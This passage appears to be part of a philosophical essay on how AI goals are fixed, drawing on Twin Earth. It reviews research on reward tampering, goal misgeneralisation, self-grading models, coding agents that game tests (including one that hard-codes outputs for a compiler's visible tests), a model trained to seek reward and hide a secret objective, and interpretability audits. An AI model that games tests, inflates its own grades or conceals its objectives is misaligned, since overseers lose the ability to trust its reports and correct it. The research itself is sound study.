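*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of arrows that show which variables can affect which others. An agent can have a reason to change a variable as a means to more reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that variable, to its reward. Even when there is such a path, the incentive may be absent, because an arrow shows only that one variable *can* affect another.

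In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The diagram has a path from the agent's action to the state of the lens, then to the observation and the reward. They treat Hibbard's proposal as a way to avoid this problem. Under this proposal, the reward depends on the agent's belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what happens next.

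But a path may now run through the predictive model, since changing the model changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that considers how a new model would alter its later choices may have a reason to keep the old one, even if the new one is more accurate. Everitt and colleagues show that a designer can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model would guide all its future choices. The result assumes that the reward function doesn't change and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

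Even this agent will do the right thing only if the reward function matches how its beliefs are encoded. Suppose a belief state of (0.9, 0.1) means that the robot is 90 per cent sure the tank holds H2O, and the reward function returns the first number. After further training, the model could predict just as well but store the two numbers in the opposite order. The same confidence in H2O would then appear as (0.1, 0.9), and the robot would start draining good tanks even though neither the tanks nor its knowledge of them had changed.

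The diagrams also don't remove the limits that observation places on what the agent can know. Everitt and colleagues note that a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises. If the agent trains its model only to predict observations, training doesn't favour representing the contents of the tank unless some possible observation would reveal them.

### The pointers problem

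John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a related difficulty with the values of the people an AI is supposed to help. Most of the things in a person's world model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are *latent variables*, which the person infers from sense data. People's values depend on these variables, but also on how things actually are, whatever anyone believes. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out whether it's true.

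Suppose an AI tries to learn these values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, and people rank that world no lower than the others. They rank worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI could conclude that people mainly want such killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible *actions* would help only if they could predict the consequences.

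To do better, the AI must find out what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model. *The Pointers Problem* stresses that nothing may correspond to them. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopted this person's model would be wrong about the world, but in a more accurate model "the happiness of ghosts" might have no meaning. Hibbard's specifications face the same problem, and he does not detail how an algorithm would match them to a model.

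The problem seems easier for trees. The same pattern occurs in many places, and examining one tree is informative about others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognise it. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee such a translation. In the exact case with two observed variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a latent variable Λ qualifies if

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ.

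Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, and once Λ is known, neither observation gives further information about the other.

Suppose a laboratory analyses two samples from a tank that holds either H2O or XYZ. Either analysis is enough to identify the liquid, and if the analyses have nothing else in common, the kind of liquid meets both conditions. If the samples are photographed instead, neither photograph is enough to identify the kind, so it fails the first condition, though "clear liquid" might still meet both. The guarantee covers the distinction between H2O and XYZ when the observations include suitable tests, but not when they are only photographs. Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately.

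An AI trained on human writing may well have a variable that corresponds closely to what people mean by "water". Its designers would still have to find that variable and make the utility function depend on it. If the function also depends on human values, changing those values might be easier for the AI than satisfying them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) therefore proposes that an AI learn people's values statistically and evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another.

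### The same estimate on two planets

Hibbard's utility is still a function of the interaction history, and Wyeth and Hutter treat his proposal as a special case of theirs. Suppose no observation can distinguish Earth from Twin Earth. Duplicate robots on the two planets store the same history, initial beliefs and utility function, so they calculate the same *u*(*h*).

Let the true utility of a full tank be 1 if it holds H2O and 0 if it holds XYZ. If both robots estimate it at *p*, the estimate is too low by 1 − *p* on Earth and too high by *p* on Twin Earth. The two errors add up to 1, so the estimate is off by at least 0.5 on one of the planets. If the robots are 80 per cent sure that the tank holds H2O, they are off by 0.2 on Earth and by 0.8 on Twin Earth. More intelligence would not help, because their history does not contain the information needed to tell H2O from XYZ.

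An agent that judges itself by its own estimates can miss this loss. By its own estimates, the robot that was 90 per cent sure which of two lakes held the H2O could not have done better. But someone who knew which lake it was would get a reward of 1 every time, so the robot falls short by 0.1 on average. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the general point that replacing a hidden reward with the agent's estimate of it can change how far the agent falls short of an agent that knows its true environment.

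Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem "unsolvable" if no policy is best for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. But they found that neural networks could reach nearly optimal behaviour in some of these problems. Their simulated plant-watering robot learned to estimate the rewards it couldn't see from the ones it could. This works when similar situations have similar rewards, but otherwise the robot can apply its estimates to cases where they are wrong. XYZ is an extreme case, since it resembles H2O in everything the robot can detect. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduce the risk of such errors by having the agent consider many possible reward models and plan for the worst of them.

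A utility function over a world model can direct an agent towards unobserved parts of the world, but the agent's success depends on its evidence. Similarly, Hibbard cared about his dogs themselves, and he could have been wrong about how they were.

### What does the model's "water" denote?

So far the two robots have had the same goal, H2O, and one has failed to achieve it. This assumes that their models represent H2O and XYZ separately and that the label "H2O" means H2O on both planets. Suppose instead that each robot's model has a single variable, *W*, which is 1 when the tank is full of "water" and 0 otherwise, and that the stored utility function is *u*(*W*) = *W*. To say whether a real tank satisfies this goal, we need a map *g* from states of the world to values of *W*. The true utility of a world state *s* is then *u*(*g*(*s*)).

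| What determines the map | Earth robot: H2O / XYZ | Twin Earth robot: H2O / XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| The liquid the robot learned from | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| The job the liquid does | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The robots have the same *u* in both rows. In the first row, their goals differ, and each robot achieves its own by filling its tank from a local lake. In the second row, they share a goal that either liquid satisfies. The stored utility function does not determine which row is correct. Hibbard says explicitly that the variable in his utility formula belongs to the agent's model and not to the environment. What the variable denotes depends on which theory of content is right, such as one based on causal history or one based on function.

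A utility function can therefore be world-directed without having wide content, which can differ between internal duplicates. For example, duplicate robots on the two planets can share the world-directed goal of having something drinkable in the tank. If each robot's goal is instead to have the liquid it learned from, the goal is still world-directed, but what counts as achieving it differs between them.

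Specifications stored inside the robot don't determine which liquid its goal is about either. Duplicates have the same text, pictures and recordings in memory, and will match them to the same variable. A designer who wants the goal to depend on a particular substance could keep the standard outside the robot, for example as a sealed bottle of liquid and a machine that reports whether the tank holds the same substance. The bottle would contain H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Both machines would report a match whenever the robots used local water, so the robots could remain exact duplicates while aiming at different liquids. The designer would have to guard the bottle, because anyone who replaced its contents could redirect the robot without touching its software.

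## What do trained agents do when a goal and its usual signs separate?

The designers of a formal agent decide what its utility function ranks, but the developers of most real AI systems never write one. They reward the results they like, and training makes those results more common. The trained agent may then pursue the intended result or something that usually came with it.

In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. A fake apricot that fools the observer earns the same reward as a real one.

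If no fakes appeared during training, "put an apricot on the plate" and "make the observer see an apricot" earned rewards on exactly the same occasions, so the rewards could not favour either goal. A more careful observer would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about an AI that learns from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the AI may learn either to predict the correct label or to predict the label the engineer would give.

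If fakes did appear and the observer rewarded them, the reward was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this *goal misspecification*, in which the goal developers give a model is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. A better observer would help with misspecification, but misgeneralisation calls for more varied training.

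### The apricot problem in symbols

Arbital turns the example into a toy problem with four kinds of variable at each time step:

- *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ are hidden facts about the environment, and *E*₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- *S* is the camera image, a complicated function of these facts.
- *A* is the agent's action, which helps determine the facts at the next step.
- *R* is the reward, which depends on the environment and on the action.

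Early in training, the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions. Only *E*₁ to *E*ₘ can then vary, and the remaining facts stay at zero. Under those conditions the reward is accurate:

if *E*ₘ₊₁ = … = *E*ₙ = 0, then *R* = *E*₁.

Later the range widens, and some non-zero values of the remaining facts now produce a reward with no apricot on the plate. The agent can bring about these values more easily than it can supply apricots. According to Arbital, an agent trained by current methods will probably supply apricots at first and then switch to the easier route. The problem is how to train an agent that instead uses the wider range to supply apricots more effectively.

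In one approach, the designers treat the apricot as a hidden cause of the camera image and the reward, identify it while the agent is still passive, and make it the agent's lasting target. They can't easily be sure they have identified the right cause. *Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal along these lines, would have an AI search its world model for objects that move like the animals in a video. The proposal acknowledges that the AI might instead pick out the camera's screen, where the pixels move in the same way.

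The other approach is to teach the agent not to tamper. The designers widen its range of actions in stages, and each stage offers an easier way to get the reward without supplying an apricot. In the early stages, an extra signal *Q* marks such rewards as fake. The designers then switch *Q* off and see whether the agent avoids new shortcuts. The method counts as a solution only if the agent also gets better at supplying apricots as its range widens. Without this requirement, simply switching off the agent's learning could count as a solution.

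Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is easier to try but more ad hoc. If a stranger starts interfering with the reward button, an agent that has only learned not to interfere might follow the stranger's false rewards, whereas an agent whose goal is apricots would have no reason to.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The first experiments on goal misgeneralisation used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in games where the goal had a reliable sign, then separated the two.

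| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

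The CoinRun agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, and in the test it still avoided enemies and obstacles, but these skills no longer took it to the coin. It was not completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed it less often than it would have if it couldn't see it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. The maze agent's behaviour was harder to change. It kept favouring the corner even after training in which the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large region around that corner.

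The maze with a line is the closest to a Twin Earth case. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour rather than shape. But every training sample was a yellow line, and nothing in the samples determined which property something had to share with them to count as the same. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the goal is ambiguous and that the agent has misgeneralised only if its designer meant a line. The paper also warns that an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is poor evidence that the agent prefers it.

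In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a level with 10 keys and 3 chests usually distinguishes an agent that values keys for their own sake from one that wants only chests, because only the first makes long detours for spare keys. A level with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguishes them, because both have to collect the keys.

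Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern in other kinds of system. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training it could follow a partner that visited them correctly. In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order, and the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. It would have scored better by standing still. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of ability and not of goal.

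Another agent collected apples and picked up shields to defend itself against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

Misgeneralisation does not require rewards. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked sums that each contained two unknown quantities. In the examples, the model's replies were questions to the user about the unknowns, followed by the answer. Gopher's reply to "6 + 2" was "What's 6?"

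Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does. Varied training works well if the designers know which sign to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a less demanding method, in which an agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards, and came to pursue the coin. The designers still had to provide those levels.

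### Models that grade themselves

Language models increasingly help to evaluate their own answers during training. A high grade is normally a sign of a good answer, but a model that grades itself can give a high grade to a bad answer. In formal theory, this is a case of wireheading. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested for wireheading in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles.

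The models were trained under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. When Llama summarised articles under the third condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from the outside measure, its accuracy was about 0.20.

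Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting a model's accuracy from the average grade it gave itself. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Letting the grade set the reward therefore added about 0.37, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. Some of the rest may instead come from the accuracy measure, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary and so can underrate a good summary that uses different words. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20, even when the grade set the reward.

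Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a high grade did not always replace good work. This experiment is a case of misspecification, since the developers rewarded high grades and the models produced them. It doesn't show that the models came to believe their summaries were good. Researchers could test this by showing a trained model its old summaries, mixed with summaries by others, and asking it to choose the better ones when no grade was at stake.

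### Coding agents that pass the tests

A programmer who asks an AI agent for working software usually judges the result by running tests. Passing the tests is a sign that the software works, and recent experiments have separated passing from working in several ways.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by violating the instructions, which the researchers call cheating. On one set of realistic tasks, with a single expected answer changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. On another, in which the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. But on shorter programming puzzles with one expected answer changed, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time,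 so a model's rate of cheating depends on the task.

In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave agents 30 larger projects, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that used the features together. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

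In the most extreme case, an agent was supposed to write a C compiler. It wrote a program that stored the right outputs for the visible tests and looked them up, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the automatic search discarded it because its visible score was lower.

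Such deliberate exploits were rare, however. More often the agent had built parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent was deliberately gaming the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. An agent may want a working database but fail to build one.

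The newest results come from Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, who used short tasks with one faulty test. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. The rates rose sharply when agents could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had the label "accepted":

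| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

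Some agents cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Of 68 team agents with an empty record, 4 cheated. Of 68 lone agents who also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. The statement about acceptance did not make the test more accurate or remove the rule against cheating. It may have given the agents a reason to pursue a pass, or led them to think people wanted one.

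### A different goal or a mistaken belief?

The CoinRun agent raises the same question. It may have wanted to reach the right-hand end of the level, or it may have wanted the coin and misjudged where the coin was. Either could explain its behaviour, as with the robot that pumped XYZ into its tank. The agent would go right if it valued only the end of the level, whatever it believed about the coin, and it would also go right if it valued only the coin and was 95 per cent sure that the coin was at the end.

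Langosco and colleagues' formal test for misgeneralisation doesn't address this ambiguity. It measures whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed rule that maps what it sees to a move. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and only 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The test therefore distinguishes purposeful from aimless movement. But it compares possible goals and not possible beliefs, so an agent with the right goal and an outdated map could get the same score as one with the wrong goal.

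In training, the coin was always beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. In another experiment, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. This suggests that the agent wasn't aiming for the wall, but it could still have been aiming for the coin, because an agent that expected to find the coin further to the right would also have kept going.

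A tester could instead change what the agent knows and leave everything else alone:

| Test | Agent that wants the right-hand end | Agent that wants the coin but expects it there |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a cheap look at the whole level | Declines | Accepts, unless it is nearly certain |
| Show it where the coin is | Still goes right | Goes to the coin |
| Let it reach the end and find no coin | Stays there | Goes back to search |

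The more confident the agent is about where the coin is, the less it should give up to look, as with the robot that could pay for a chemical assay. If looking always reveals the coin, an agent that is 95 per cent sure of its location should give up at most 5 per cent of the coin's value to look.

A refusal is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the agent doesn't care about the coin. Suppose 80 per cent of agents that wanted the coin would accept the look, and 10 per cent of agents that wanted the end would accept it out of curiosity or by accident. If the tester thought both goals equally likely beforehand, a refusal makes it 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely that the agent wants the end as that it wants the coin. Showing the agent the coin is a better test, because it also works on an agent that is too confident to look.

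These tests assume that the agent can use what it learns. The CoinRun agent had no memory and chose each action from the current screen alone. What it saw at the start of a level could not help it later, and it could not remember finding no coin and turn back. Crediting such an agent with a mistaken belief about where the coin is adds little, since it had no stored belief for evidence to correct and "it goes right" predicts its behaviour just as well.

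Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent could remember the correct order after its partner had gone, and it received evidence about the order without having to seek it out. It still followed the wrong partner, so a mistaken belief about the order is a less plausible explanation. But perhaps the agent had never learned what a negative reward meant. The researchers could test this by removing the partner and seeing whether the agent changed course after a penalty.

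Testers can tell a language model the facts. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record included a note that the test was faulty. If agents had cheated because they thought the test was correct, the note should have stopped them. It cut cheating from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna. A false belief about the test could explain about half of the cheating by the first two models and very little of gpt-5.6-luna's. However, the same record still labelled the cheat "accepted". An agent that read both the note and the label could have concluded that its employers wanted a pass even from a faulty test, which would be a mistaken belief about people.

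Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a model's beliefs about what people want strongly affect whether it cheats. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when it was told more clearly to stop and report a flawed test, and o3's fell from over 85 to 33 per cent. A model whose only goal was to pass the tests would have had little reason to change its behaviour, unless it expected to be caught.

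They also let the models flag a task for a human and stop. On the realistic tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging a task meant giving up any chance of a pass, so in most of these cases GPT-5 and o3 were not determined to pass by any means. But the offer also implied that some tasks contained errors, so it changed the models' beliefs as well as their options. To separate the two effects, a tester could run four versions of each task: with a warning about errors, with the option to flag, with both and with neither.

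Even a model's own explanation may not help. Claude Opus 4.1 once followed a faulty test and said it did so to keep the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

When an agent pursues the same sign in many different settings, a mistaken belief becomes a less likely explanation for its behavior. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on many tasks whose rewards it could earn by exploiting flaws. The model later broke rules in simulated security exercises to get an answer key, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and was willing to interfere with its own reward. A desire for high scores explains all of these actions, while explaining them by mistaken beliefs would require a different belief for each one.

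## Can an AI's goals be read from its internal states alone?

Engineers can copy every number in an AI system while it runs, including its weights and its *activations*, the values a network computes as it processes a particular input. Nobody can do this with a person. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a system does in terms of its internal mechanisms. If it could uncover a system's goals, testers would rely less on behaviour, which often could result from either a wrong goal or a mistaken belief.

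Experiments can support the claim that researchers can find internal states connected with a goal and use them to predict what an AI system will do. Twin Earth cases challenge only a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that these states alone determine what the goal is about.

### Logging what a system wants

Much interpretability research looks for the concepts that are active in a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the complete proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has the goal of refusing them loans. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify *propositional attitudes*,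 such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so.

His central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a second system that lists the most important of these attitudes as they occur. A log for the water robot might begin:

- Goal: the tank is full of water.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): if I lower the hose, the tank will fill.
- Goal: I lower the hose.

The idea comes from a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Engineers have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, though nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Even so, Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

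Current methods are weakest at identifying goals. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from a network's activations. Researchers have used probes to recover the position of the pieces from a network that plays Othello, but they could train those probes only because they knew what was on each square. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need systems whose goals they already knew. Another tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to concepts. A feature for water might be active whether the robot wants water, sees water or expects a leak. Some models reason in writing, and their text sometimes includes plain statements of their goals, but it is often a poor guide to what produced their answers.

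### Three answers to externalism

Suppose these methods improve until an engineer can produce a full log. If externalism is correct, the word "water" in the first entry is still a problem, because the robots from the Earth and twin laboratories have identical internal states but apparently different goals. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this. The logger can take facts about the environment as an additional input, it can record only narrow content, or it can use environmental facts where they are available and fairly narrow descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here", where they are not.

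The table shows how each might record the robots' goal. For narrow content, it uses the diagonal proposition.

| What the log uses | Earth robot: the tank is full of … | Twin laboratory's robot: the tank is full of … |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental facts | H2O | XYZ |
| Narrow content | the stuff this goal came from | the stuff this goal came from |
| A mixture | the clear liquid around here | the clear liquid around here |

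Only the first log lets owners see at a glance whether a robot wants what they want. If they need H2O and buy a robot from the twin laboratory, they can see from an entry about XYZ that it has the wrong goal before it fills a tank. But whoever writes this log has to know where the weights came from. Chalmers admits that some of the relevant facts may be unknown, and that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify them. For example, the reward-trained robot's training involved a liquid, a gauge and a lamp, and the logger needs a theory of content to decide which of them belongs in the entry.

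A log of narrow content is enough to answer many questions about what the robot will do, such as whether it would stop pumping if someone propped up the float, or try to hide a broken gauge from an inspector. Duplicates would do the same things in the same circumstances, whichever liquid their goals are about. The log is therefore enough to address most worries about deception and tampering, but not worries about results. For those, the engineer must still find out whether the liquid in the nearest lake would poison anyone.

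The mixed log suits everyday monitoring. An engineer on Earth who reads "the clear liquid around here" can predict the robot's behaviour and, knowing what is in the local lakes, work out that its goal is to get H2O. Chalmers thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power. But if the robot is shipped to Twin Earth, an engineer there may take "here" to mean Twin Earth. Writing "the clear liquid at the laboratory that trained it" instead would avoid this mistake, but the log would then also need to record where that laboratory was.

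### The mouse that looks for something yellow

All three answers assume that there is a definite goal to record. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that a goal is partly defined by the external environment and need not be completely encoded inside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search a grid for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse can still be directed towards cheese. A researcher who examined its brain would find a representation of something yellow but none of cheese.

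Whether the mouse's goal is cheese depends on facts the example leaves out. Suppose someone puts a yellow sponge in the grid. If the mouse runs to the sponge, bites it and goes on searching, it seems to have made a mistake about where the cheese was. If it stops searching once it reaches the sponge, "something yellow" describes its goal better, however much cheese it encountered in the past. Saying that its history makes it mistaken even then would require a theory such as Millikan's, which the example alone doesn't supply.

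Another of their examples is more persuasive. An astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, because Venus is what people see in the evening sky. Inspecting her brain would not reveal which planet that is. Their third example, in which a therapist tells a client that she is really searching for recognition, is weaker evidence. The wish for recognition could be inside the client without her having noticed it.

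Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely a goal should be described, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it would accept buffalo cheese or cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a model fits the agent. This conclusion seems too strong. An experimenter could answer many of their questions by offering the mouse a choice, and if some have no answer, the mouse's goal may simply be partly vague, like most people's goals.

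### A thousand small networks

They also trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. Each task used points from its own pair of clusters, which a linear boundary could separate, so every network could learn its task. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify, from a network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result.

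Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the failure to *multiple realisability*, the fact that very different mechanisms can do the same job. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weight pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (−2, −3) all multiply the input by 6. A classifier given only the separate weights may never learn to use their product, which determines what the network does.

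But the weights may still have contained the information. A network's weights determine how it sorts every possible point. If networks trained on the two tasks sort some points differently, their weights contain enough to tell them apart, and the classifiers failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Someone who ran a few points from each task through a network could probably have quickly identified the task it was trained on.

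The result therefore gives little evidence about the goals of agents. A network that sorts points doesn't choose means to an end or need to track its progress. Researchers who study an agent also usually read its activations during a task, which are easier to interpret than raw weights. The experiment does give a good reason not to expect a goal-detector built for one model to work on another.

It also tests the reverse of a Twin Earth case. Its networks had different weights even when they shared a task, whereas the robots from the two laboratories have the same weights and apparently different goals. Even perfect classifier accuracy would have shown only that different tasks produce detectable differences between networks.

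### Maps and plans inside an agent

Other researchers have found information about goals inside an agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through mazes towards a goal square. The model received the whole maze as text. They recorded its activations before it began to reason and used a probe to predict what was in each cell.

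The probe classified roughly 70 per cent of cells correctly. It identified the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the maze, though it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Another probe decoded the agent's plans from activations taken after the model had reasoned. It predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

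These maps help to separate a wrong goal from a mistaken belief. Arghal and colleagues checked whether the agent's bad moves would have been good on the map they had decoded, and on average 58 per cent would have been. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for the right square with only a rough idea of where it was. But the decoded map did not predict the moves better overall, since about 83 per cent of all moves were optimal on it, compared with about 87 per cent on the real map. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, although this also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

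It is also unclear whether the agent used the states the probe read. Its choices did not change when the researchers altered activations in a single layer of the network, only when they altered all the layers at once. The probe found a representation of the goal square's *location*, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. The researchers already knew where the agent was trying to go because they had told it in the prompt.

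### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit is a harder test, because the auditors don't know the objective beforehand. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and challenged four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers in training. These included favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

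*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. But that team also couldn't inspect the model's internal states and could only send it queries, whereas the other three had both the training data and the model's weights. The result therefore did not show how much auditors could learn from internal states alone.

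Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later audited the same model without access to its training data. Their tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two modified copies of a language model. The first receives an activation and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In a typical successful audit, an AI auditor asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer and applied the tool to that answer. The tool's description identified the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

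Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most rarely reveal it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

| Audit | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Secret objective, 2025 | Training data and the model's internal states | 3 of 3 teams |
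| Secret objective, 2025 | Queries to the model only | 0 of 1 team |
| Same model, 2026 | No training data or autoencoder | under 3% of audits |
| Same model, 2026 | Autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% of audits |
| 56 models, 2026 | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of audits |
| 56 models, 2026 | Conversation and the best prompting tool | 58.0% of audits |

The figures for the autoencoder come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They are low, but well above those for auditors with other interpretability tools. The audits can't be compared directly because they used different models and standards of success.

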